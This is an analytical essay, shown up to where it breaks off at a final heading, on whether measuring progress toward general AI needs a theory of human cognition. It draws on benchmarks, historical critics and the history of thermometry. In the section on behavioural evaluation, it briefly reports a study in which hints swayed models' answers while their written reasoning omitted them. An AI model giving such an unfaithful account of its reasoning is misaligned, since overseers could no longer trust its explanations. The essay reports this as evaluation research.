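# Does Judging Progress Toward General AI Require a Theory of Human Cognition?

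## How progress toward general AI could be judged, and what counts as a theory of the mind

Several large companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close these companies are, and they disagree about what such a measure would require. Some think it requires a tested account of how people think, while others think progress can be measured before such an account exists.

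Informed people currently disagree widely about how near AGI is. At the start of April 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), put himself at "70-80%" of the way there in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. That same week, Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, contrasted this estimate with the views of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who had said in *The Grand AGI Delusion*, "We aren't close to AGI". The comparison is a bit unfair because Marcus's remarks come from a talk in October 2025, before the December model releases that Brockman regards as a turning point.

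In a cleaner case from February 2026, two groups disagreed about the same systems. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this answer rested on a conceptual error.

Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In the spring, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed, but his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Buntz reports that Huang said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. In September, after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model, Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*), but AI researchers continued to argue about it.

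But agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that people credit each other with general intelligence based on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that machines should be judged the same way (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone are weak evidence. Brockman conceded to Kantrowitz that where to draw the line is currently more of a "vibe" than science.

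### Building a general AI and judging one

Marcus also argues in the talk that the mind has parts that work in different ways, whereas large language models (LLMs, systems trained to predict the next word across enormous bodies of text) do only one of the things a mind does. Marcus therefore favours hybrid systems with specialised components. Brockman is betting instead on a single architecture, with slight adjustments for speech, images or code.

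That is a dispute about how to *build* general AI. The claim that building it requires a theory of the mind is separate from the claim that *judging* progress requires one, and either could be true without the other. Suppose only engineers who understand the mind's parts can build a general AI. Someone without that understanding might still recognise the finished machine by putting it to work, much as a passenger can tell that an aeroplane flies. Or suppose that scale and trial and error are enough to build one. (Natural selection produced human minds without a theory.) The engineers might then succeed but be unable to show that they had, or to tell at the halfway point that they were halfway.

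People confuse the claim that building general AI requires a theory of human cognition with the claim that judging progress toward it does, partly because the same facts seem to bear on both. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. The increasingly capable systems built without one over the past fifteen years seem to refute this, but only if they are getting closer to general intelligence. If judging progress also requires such a theory, we may be unable to tell whether they are until we have one.

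### Three things that go by the name of "theory"

How demanding it is to ask for a theory of cognition depends on what would count as one.

In the strict sense, a theory of human cognition is a mechanistic account of how people perceive, learn, remember, reason and act, with predictions that have held up in tests. For memory alone, such an account would have to specify what a person stores, how a cue retrieves one item rather than another, and which mistakes follow. Psychology has accounts like this only for parts of the mind.

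Some researchers use "theory" to mean a working computer architecture of the mind, a program with fixed components, such as a memory store and a rule for choosing the next step, that they run on the same tasks as human volunteers. A well-known example is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and co-workers developed over several decades. Its users compare the program's response times and errors with people's. Because an architecture has to run, it cannot have some of the gaps that a verbal theory can, but it can still match the human data while working differently from the mind.

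An ability taxonomy is much more modest. It lists the abilities people have and how they group, but it need not explain how any of them works. A definition of AGI published in 2025 relies on one, as does *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework with ten broad faculties. Burnell and colleagues disclaim any attempt at a definitive account of cognition and note that many debates in the field remain open. They drew their list from decades of experiments, so a taxonomy still depends on scientific findings, but only on those about which abilities people have.

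If judging progress toward general AI requires a complete mechanistic account of the mind, nobody can do it now, and probably nobody will for a long time. Researchers have already made a start if a decent taxonomy is enough.

### What a system computes, and how

Burnell and colleagues justify leaving mechanisms out by citing the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated several levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. Marr's example was a cash register. The first level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The second level is how it adds. It might hold numbers as decimal digits, add from the right and carry, or it might work in binary. The third level is the hardware, which could be gears or chips. Two registers can perform the same computation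 using different methods and different hardware.

Applied to AI, the distinction lets an evaluator test what a system accomplishes without taking a position on how it works. Marr had a more demanding standard in mind. For addition, one can write down exactly which output belongs to which input, and why. The DeepMind taxonomy describes social cognition as, roughly, interpreting social information and responding appropriately, but no one has written down the function that takes a social situation to the appropriate response. The taxonomy therefore sets aside how a system works, as Marr allowed, but doesn't give a full theory of what the system has to compute.

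In the comments on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin restated an old objection to ignoring altogether how a system produces its outputs. He argued that, in principle, a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any test that runs through a keyboard, and no one would think the table intelligent. The usual answer is that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin considers its size irrelevant, since the example only has to show that the right outputs do not guarantee intelligence. How much this matters in practice depends on what the test is for.

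### Four jobs for a yardstick

A yardstick, meaning any procedure that places AI systems relative to general intelligence, can have four rather different jobs:

- putting systems in order;
- showing how far is left to go;
- predicting performance on tasks that nobody has tested;
- telling a real ability from a trick.

Benchmarks are good at ranking models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems with short answers, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. We can rank two models by their GSM8K scores without using any psychology.

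The ordering lasts until saturation, the point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, went this way quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the statistical noise in their scores. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. (Their index can also run high when the leading models bunch together at a low score, a condition they would rather call stagnation.)

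The count depends on a judgment about noise. To stop giant tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model gets 95% and the fifth gets 94%, this means calculating the standard error as if there were 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.2 points, so the one-point gap is within the noise and the benchmark is put in the most saturated category. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error is about 0.3 points and the gap is clear. When the researchers reran the analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. How to treat test size is a statistical question that a theory of the mind would not help answer.

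Ranking models is harder across several benchmarks. If one model is better at code and another at reading images, an overall ranking requires weighting those abilities, and a taxonomy can list which abilities to include without giving their weights.

Saying that AI is "70-80%" of the way to general intelligence requires an end point and a unit. The usual end point is a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The choice of group can greatly change the result. For example, a system might outscore 60 of 100 randomly chosen adults on a mathematics test but only 5 of 100 mathematicians. Both results would be correct, and either could be used to describe how the system compares with humans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes "human-level" claims in general for depending on the benchmark and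 on who took it. Often there is no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found a comparison with people in 32.4% of them.

Even a good baseline ranks a system among people but doesn't quite measure how far it is from general intelligence. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th may not take the same amount of improvement as moving from the 89th to the 99th. Some psychologists also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in people or machines. Abilities can conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly, partly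 for the same reason. If Gopnik is right, a single percentage is the wrong way to report progress. Her claim is about how cognition is organised, so here, at least, theory does affect the measurement. Researchers have to decide what the full range of abilities includes before they can report what fraction a system covers.

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people mostly care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than whether it can pass a particular benchmark. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics problems, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did markedly worse on newly written problems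 of the same type, probably because their training data had included the originals or something close to them.

People's exam results predict their performance on untested tasks fairly well. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the same score from a machine does not justify the same expectations. This could be an argument for theory, since evaluators who knew why scores carry over in humans could check whether the same reason holds for a machine. An easier option is to look for regularities in the machines' own scores. Kearns did this with results from a public leaderboard of language models, starting with the latent factor model, a tool from psychology that explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Used alone, the factor model mostly recovered the size of each language model. Kearns then built in the known relation between size and performance,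 and the combined model predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than earlier methods based on size trends. The method took a statistical technique from psychology but did not rely on any account of how people think. However, the left-out tests were still benchmark tests, and a regularity among benchmarks may not extend to ordinary jobs.

The demand for theory is most persuasive when the question is whether a system has a real ability or is using a trick. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, then did the same with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also cite a newer study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was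 thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway.

That is good evidence of different processes underneath similar answers. It is weaker evidence that judging requires a theory of the mind, because the difference showed up in *behaviour*, once somebody thought to vary the evidence and look at confidence. Psychology suggested where to look, which is a real contribution and a much smaller one than a validated theory of judgment. (The paper's list of things that models cannot do describes the systems of early 2026 and has partly dated. The argument about processes doesn't depend on it.)

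Tests can also underestimate a system. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses the distinction between performance, what a system does on a given occasion, and competence, what it is able to do. A model may fail a reasoning test because it gets the required answer format wrong. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require specific formats that can themselves be difficult.

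Inspecting the machine's internals would be enough to expose a look-up table, and that takes knowledge of the machine rather than of people. Maudlin asks for more, holding that to call something intelligent is to judge that it does what people do in an appropriately similar way. When another commenter asked whether outstanding results could ever suffice by themselves, Maudlin said no. Maudlin also grants that nobody yet understands how people do it. For now, the judgment that LLMs are not intelligent has to rest on what is known of their origins, which is that engineers built them and they did not evolve, grow up or go to school. That may be a sound reason for suspicion, but it applies equally to every model engineers release, so it cannot show whether the latest one is any closer to general AI than the last.

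## Allen and Greaves, Veres, and Goertzel: why progress may be invisible without a theory

### The first-step fallacy

Researchers were drawing conclusions about general AI from narrow successes long before language models existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of a field that believed it was "inching along a continuum" toward AI, on which even the most trivial advance counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

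The monkey did get closer to the moon, by perhaps 20 metres out of roughly 384,000 kilometres. We can see how small that gain is because we know the distance, and we know climbing won't take the monkey much further because trees stop growing. AI researchers in the 1960s didn't know how far away general intelligence was or whether their methods would reach a limit.

Mitchell explains why we can't judge a machine's progress by how hard people find the tasks it does. Machines mastered chess, which few people play well, long before they could walk down a crowded pavement, which most people do without thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained this by saying that perception and movement have been evolving for a very long time, and that people don't notice how much these abilities involve.

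Still, pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a particular first step leads nowhere. Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as steps toward something bigger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue led mainly to better chess programs. GPT-3's successors are the systems that Chen and colleagues now credit with human-level intelligence. Mitchell also quotes, among other optimistic forecasts, a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That looks far less rash today than it did in 2021. Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer at MIT, had made the logical point against Dreyfus in the 1960s in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*: failing to imagine how a program could do something does not show that no program can. (One section has the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess",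 and the next is "Nor Can Dreyfus".)

### A claim about building, and how to turn it into one about judging

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machines would surpass human abilities by about 2045, which he and others call the singularity. Kurzweil based much of his case on the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

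Allen and Greaves expected understanding of human cognition to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they explain that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how all the parts function together.

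According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. The third doesn't obviously require a theory of human cognition, and it is the closest to what AI companies later attempted.

All of this concerns how to *build* general AI. It becomes a claim about judging progress if one adds the premise that, when there is only one route to a goal, only steps along that route count as progress. If the only route to general AI runs through a theory of cognition, then a program built without the theory isn't progress, however well it scores, and progress should be measured by how much of the theory scientists have.

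The complexity brake would make progress very hard to measure. Suppose researchers understand 10 of the 50 mechanisms they believe the mind contains. A few years later they understand 15, but they have also discovered that there are at least 150. They know more than before, yet their estimate of how far they have come has dropped from 20% to at most 10%. Until the list of mechanisms stops growing, nobody can say what fraction of the work is done.

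The added premise is doubtful, though, because success by any other route would refute it. Allen and Greaves also had no theory when they judged how far researchers had to go, writing that they were "just scraping the surface". AI Impacts comments that evaluating their claims would take more comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. Allen and Greaves needed a measure of progress to support their conclusion that human-level AI was far away, but they didn't offer one.

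### Birds and aeroplanes

Kurzweil (2011) answered the following week in *Kurzweil responds*, partly by estimating how much there is to understand. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, but Kurzweil estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. Experience adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn from experience too. However, a short design can still produce a system that is hard to understand. For example, the code that trains a language model can be quite short, but the resulting network is extremely hard to understand.

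Kurzweil wanted to study the brain and borrow methods from it, so he disagreed with Allen and Greaves less about the value of understanding it than about how much understanding was necessary and how fast it would come. His more direct reply to them was that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". Cannon (2011) went further in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

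The familiar version of this reply is that aircraft did not wait for a theory of birds. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without knowing how a bird's muscles, feathers and nerves work together. They did have some theory, including their own wind-tunnel measurements of lift, but it was about wings in moving air and not about animals. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that building general AI requires a theory of the mind. (It leaves the bird example itself untouched. Allen and Greaves were talking about simulating a bird, and for that one does have to know about birds.)

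It is a weaker answer to someone worried about judging progress. The witnesses at Kitty Hawk could see that the machine flew, but a few years earlier, measurements might have misled them. A balloon carried two men across the English Channel in 1785. More than a century later, Otto Lilienthal, whose work inspired the Wrights, flew his gliders a few hundred metres at most. Anyone who measured progress toward the aeroplane by distance travelled would have put the balloon far ahead. They would have needed to know something about lift and control to see that the glider was the better start.

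### Python without its grammar

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for arguments that might change its views about AI, including its estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. Csaba Veres, a researcher on language and computing, responded with three essays arguing that the chance was close to zero. The last, *My argument against AGI*, sets out the reasoning in steps.

Veres begins by observing that most theories of human reasoning and language describe the mind as a classical symbol system, which applies rules to symbols according to their form. The rule "A and B, therefore A" works whatever A and B stand for, because the A at the end is the same symbol as the A at the beginning. Early AI researchers built programs on this principle but did not achieve general intelligence. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, succeeded at tasks like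 translation without such rules built in. Some of its proponents inferred that the human mind isn't a symbol system either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called the success of machine translation the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI.

Veres then applies the same inference to the programming language Python. Neural networks write syntactically correct Python, and on Veres's account they do so without using its grammar. By Hinton's reasoning, Python would not be a symbolic system, but it is one, with a grammar its designers wrote down. So the inference fails, and Veres concludes that we can learn nothing about the human competence behind a task from a network's success at it. Veres adds that we therefore have no scientific reason to expect deep learning to get any closer to general intelligence than symbolic AI did.

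The Python example shows that people might use symbols for a task that a network performs without them. Veres's last step is much weaker, because one can expect deep learning to improve simply because it has been improving, without holding any view about the human mind. The conclusion also concerns what we can learn about people from a machine's success, whereas someone judging AI wants to learn about the machine and whether it will manage the next task. To apply the conclusion to machines, Veres has to assume that general abilities depend on the principles the human mind uses.

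When one commenter attributed something like that assumption to Veres, Veres didn't recall having made it, but it appeared in an exchange with another commenter, Noah Scales. Scales listed six features of human intelligence, including language, learning, planning and motor control, and argued that a machine only has to meet or exceed some standard on them. The standard could be human performance or some other measure, and nobody would have to explain how people do these things. Veres agreed about narrow skills. Chess programs win by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no person could do. But for the general skills associated with AGI, Veres thought machines would have to "rely on similar principles as the human mind", at least to some extent.

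Scales also admitted that setting a standard is hard. People call an animal stupid when it doesn't act as they think a clever animal would, without knowing what it is trying to do. They could make the same mistake with a machine that works very differently from a person.

Veres gave satisfiability as one example of a general skill. It is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning "true" or "false" to each of its parts. Veres wrote that deep learning "can't even ask the question", but Selsam and colleagues had already trained a neural network called NeuroSAT in 2018 to predict whether a formula could be made true. They could often read a suitable assignment off the network's internal activity, although NeuroSAT was much less reliable than conventional programs.

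Veres also tested GPT-3 on the rule "A and B, therefore A", where A was that the moon is made of green cheese and B was that cows chew cud. The inference is valid whether or not A is true, but GPT-3 rejected it. Veres also found no language model that could reliably identify what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A commenter tried each sentence five times on GPT-3 and got the right answer every time.

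The green-cheese failure was harder to fix. GPT-3 could sometimes make the same inference about nonsense words, but it went wrong again when the example was about the moon. When the commenter asked for step-by-step reasoning, it was right slightly less than half the time. Veres had a point about GPT-3, but it does not apply to current systems, which routinely use steps like "A and B, therefore A" in long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line.

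The deadlines for Veres's forecasts, 2043 and the end of the ten years within which AI was supposed to look "pretty silly", are both a long way off. Veres also thought that networks would struggle with tasks that require planning and were far from being able to write entire programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how, in 2026, one engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. The result was an entire program, though a port takes less planning than a new design because it has an original to follow.

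A defender of Veres could answer that none of this matters, because success doesn't reveal competence. But if no success could count in a machine's favour, it is unclear why GPT-3's failures should have counted against it. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since one well-chosen failure can expose a trick, but a model can also fail for incidental reasons, such as the wording of the question. The pronoun test suggests that Veres sometimes mistook such failures for signs of a deeper problem.

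### Ten components that work only together

A measure of progress could also err in the opposite direction, by giving a low score to a system that is well on its way to general intelligence. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) note that AI researchers broadly accept several tests for a finished general AI, such as sending a robot to university and grading it like any other student, but none for a system that is halfway there. Candidates include going into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, answering questions about a story, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. Some researchers think each of these requires something close to general intelligence, while others think a special-purpose program could do it. The only way to find out is for many people to spend a long time trying hard to build such a program.

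Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that the difficulty may come from cognitive synergy, the dependence of general intelligence on several components working together. They imagine a general AI with ten critical components, which is dramatically impaired with only eight of them and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They then add a stronger assumption, "tricky" cognitive synergy: for any given task, some much simpler system does better than six of the ten components. This could be true because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is more complicated and harder to make than one that works alone. They found this in their own work on OpenCog, a project to build a general AI out of many interacting parts.

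Suppose, for illustration, that a finished system with ten components scores 100 on some test and that each missing component halves the score. (Goertzel and Wigmore give no formula.) With nine components the system scores 50, with eight it scores 25, and with six it scores about 6. A narrow program that scores 40 beats every version with eight components or fewer, so engineers who have built eight appear to be behind the narrow program's developers. They might also take their score of 25 to mean that they are a quarter of the way there, when they have built four-fifths of the system.

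The engineers can see progress here, because the score rises with each component. But they don't know the halving rule, so they can't work out from a score of 25 that the machine has eight components. That rule is a theory of how this machine's parts combine, and the machine need not resemble a person.

The hypothesis is convenient for developers with unimpressive results. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results, though they insisted that they would love to have a good test. But if the hypothesis is true, a team on the wrong track would get the same low scores as a team that was nearly finished, so outsiders couldn't tell them apart.

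Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, wrote in the comments that the idea was familiar from people with brain injuries. Planning draws on several processes at once, so tests can reliably detect trouble with planning but seldom show which process is damaged. This supports a moderate version of cognitive synergy, but not the extreme version, because brain injuries often impair one ability and spare others.

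Another commenter, Russell Wallace, recommended a test made up of many tasks, because a system that does very well on one task may be useless at the rest. Goertzel replied that the winner would depend on how the tester weighted the tasks. He also doubted that tests designed for people would work on machines. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs of the time that solved analogies reasonably well had none of them.

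Richard Loosemore, who had made similar arguments before, described the problem as a mapping from designs to behaviour. Engineers want this mapping to be smooth, so that small design changes can produce small improvements in behaviour. Loosemore expected it to be very rough in places. Developers would get stuck there, because even a small improvement would require a huge design change that they might never find. Evolution, however, had found a relatively smooth region around the human brain by trial and error. Loosemore therefore proposed starting from cognitive psychology and staying as close as possible to the human design.

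This advice about building systems also affects how to judge them. In a smooth region, a system that performs slightly better probably has a slightly better design, so scores are a usable guide there, though they may not be elsewhere. If Loosemore is right, evaluators need to know a good deal of cognitive psychology to tell whether they can trust the scores. But Loosemore offered no evidence that the region around the human mind is smooth, or that it is the only smooth one.

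Loosemore also wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills, and would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it had learned simpler skills first. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could fake this by building in the finished skill and having the machine reveal it step by step.

### Language models as a test case

If general intelligence depends on components that are nearly useless until most of them are in place, we would expect years of poor results followed by a jump. Until then, narrow programs would keep outperforming general ones on every test.

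Language models have not followed this pattern. Companies have released improved versions every few months since ChatGPT appeared. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recalls that critics dismissed early models as "autocomplete on steroids", while current ones often seem to have a humanlike understanding of language and the world it describes. These models have also overtaken special-purpose programs at translation, summarising and answering questions. Their gains have been uneven, and a dedicated chess program still plays better chess. But tricky cognitive synergy predicts that special-purpose programs will do better on "any test", and that has been wrong for many tests.

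In an exchange under Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Josh Jordan proposed measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a large sample of text as tightly as possible. Goertzel thought that entrants would make moderate gains by tweaking the statistics, without getting much closer to general intelligence. But compressing text is closely related to predicting it. A program that gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8 can store that word in 3 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 1/2 needs only 1 bit. Today's language models also learn by predicting text. They did not come from the prize, which restricts the size and running time of entries, but years of steady improvement at prediction brought much broader abilities. Goertzel had thought that this sort of intermediate progress might not be feasible.

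Believers in cognitive synergy can reply that a language model is a huge collection of narrow skills rather than a half-built general mind, and that the jump is still to come. To test this, someone would have to describe what a half-built general mind looks like. As late as May 2026, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) said that "we have almost no language for the territory in between" narrow and general AI. It also draws attention to the human tuning and task-by-task specialisation behind benchmark scores, which suggests a check that requires no theory of the mind. If two systems get the same score, but engineers spent a year preparing one for the task and no time preparing the other, the unprepared system is better evidence of progress toward generality.

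### Behaviour as the only evidence

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) traces the habit of judging machines by their outputs to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Most commentators treat this as a practical simplification. Konigsberg thinks it also fixed what would count as evidence of intelligence, and that AI researchers have built their benchmarks on that decision ever since. Turing defended his test by saying that we cannot observe other people's inner states either. Konigsberg answers that with people we have other evidence, such as a shared biology and a similar childhood.

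In the formal part of the argument, each output *o* has a set *M*(*o*) of mechanisms that could have produced it. One mechanism might work out the answer from principles, while another recalls a similar problem from training or picks up on the format of the question. An evaluator who sees only *o* cannot tell which mechanism produced it. Konigsberg concludes that no better benchmark could solve this problem as long as evaluators observe only inputs and outputs.

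That is too pessimistic. An output can change the odds that a particular mechanism produced it, even though it can't prove which one did. Suppose that half of all models have learned the rule behind some task and pass a test of it 95% of the time, while the other half rely on shortcuts and pass 40% of the time. A model that passes then has about a 70% chance of having learned the rule. If the shortcuts work only 5% of the time on a second test, a model that passes both has about a 98% chance of having learned the rule, provided that the two results are otherwise independent. Neither test requires looking inside the model, but writing the second requires a guess about what the shortcuts are.

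Konigsberg's own evidence includes a test of this kind. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school mathematics problems in 2023, the scores of models such as GPT-3.5 fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Newer models may do better. The researchers only changed the input and looked at the output, though Konigsberg describes this as moving beyond the behavioural framework. Asking a model to explain itself, by contrast, may not help much. In another experiment, researchers added a hint, such as a professor's suggestion that a particular answer was right. The hint influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

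Konigsberg compares AI evaluation to behaviourism, the school of psychology that from 1913 until the late 1950s accepted only observable behaviour as evidence and refused to theorise about mental processes. A 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler is one example of what psychologists gained by abandoning behaviourism. They showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two figures were the same object seen from different angles or mirror images. People took about one second longer for every additional 60 degrees between the figures. Shepard and Metzler inferred that people were mentally rotating one figure at a steady speed until it matched the other.

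Shepard and Metzler learned a lot about a hidden process by timing people's answers, and reaction times are behaviour too. Konigsberg accepts that psychologists never stopped relying on behaviour. They added theories about the underlying processes that were precise enough to predict different behaviour.

Konigsberg wants AI researchers to do the same. They should stop treating a high score as proof of reasoning or understanding, and look for evidence of how the model got its answers by examining its internal circuits, disabling parts of it or altering its inputs. They should also work out how each mechanism shows up in behaviour, and follow how abilities develop during training. These requests are sensible, and they all concern the machine, so an evaluator could carry them out without a complete theory of human cognition.

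### The argument in premises

No one of these authors gives a complete argument that judging progress requires a theory of human cognition. The most persuasive argument one can put together from their work is this:

1. No test covers the full range of cognitive abilities, so a yardstick for general AI has to support conclusions about tasks that nobody has tested.
2. A score supports such conclusions only if whatever produced it would also work on the untested tasks.
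3. Very different processes can produce the same score, and some carry over to new tasks much better than others.
4. Evaluators therefore need evidence about which sort of process produced a score.
5. They can get this evidence only from a tested theory of the processes that make general intelligence possible.
6. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so this has to be a theory of human cognition.
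7. Nobody has such a theory.

If all seven are true, nobody can currently tell whether rising scores are progress toward general intelligence.

The weakest premise is the fifth, that only a theory of general intelligence can provide evidence about the process behind a score. The irrelevant sentence in the mathematics problems provided such evidence, and so did the hidden hints. In each case someone suspected a particular weakness and changed the test to look for it. It is also doubtful that the theory has to be about humans, because knowledge of the machine might work just as well.

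A defender of the argument can ask how evaluators would know which changes to try. There are endless ways to vary a test, and success on a sample of new tasks supports conclusions only about tasks that resemble the sample. Deciding which tasks resemble it takes some account of how abilities relate to one another (psychologists call a web of such testable relations a nomological network). This is a good reason to want more theory as claims get broader. It takes very little theory to support a claim that a model can do grade-school mathematics, but a lot to support a claim that it is halfway to general intelligence. In the example with ten components, a score of 25 means four-fifths of the way, but under a different rule for combining the components it could equally mean a quarter of the way.

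## Temperature: a quantity measured before it was understood

Physicists could measure temperature quite accurately before they agreed on what heat was. Around 1800, many of them thought it was an invisible fluid called caloric, while others thought it was the motion of particles, and they all used the same thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains how they managed this. If AI is like heat in this respect, researchers could measure progress toward general AI before they can explain it.

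### Ordering without numbers

People first judged heat by touch, which is unreliable. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. In the seventeenth century, experimenters began to use glass tubes in which air or liquid expanded as it got warmer. Chang calls such an instrument a thermoscope if it can only rank things from colder to hotter. It can show that a bath is hotter than a cellar, but not that the difference is twice as large as it was yesterday.

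A new instrument had to agree with the old standard well enough, but not in every case. Experimenters trusted thermoscopes because their readings mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer although a thermoscope shows the opposite. Correcting touch was reasonable because the thermoscope gave a single reading for the bowl of lukewarm water that felt warm to one hand and cool to the other.

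Ranking models by their benchmark scores is at about this stage, with people's impressions of which chatbot is cleverer in place of touch.

### Fixed points

Instrument makers needed fixed points to get from an ordering to a scale. A fixed point is an event that always happens at the same temperature. Without fixed points, nobody could compare readings from thermometers by different makers. The Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales* describes a Florentine glass-blower called Mariani whose thermometers regularly agreed with each other, while those of different glass-blowers did not.

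*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course slides on Chang's book, lists 22 proposals for fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope can test such a proposal without assigning numbers to temperatures. If its liquid stops at the same mark in melting ice every time, but at various marks in melting butter, then melting ice is the better fixed point.

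*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that by 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, which had looked like another good choice. The Royal Society of London appointed a committee to resolve the discrepancy. Air pressure explained part of it, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. The way the water boiled also seemed to matter. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the purified water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively.

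Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above the water, which gave much steadier readings. About a century later, John Aitken found that the steam's temperature was steady only because ordinary air is dusty. Without dust, steam can remain a gas below the temperature at which it usually condenses. The fixed point had worked well even though nobody knew it depended on dust.

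### The circle

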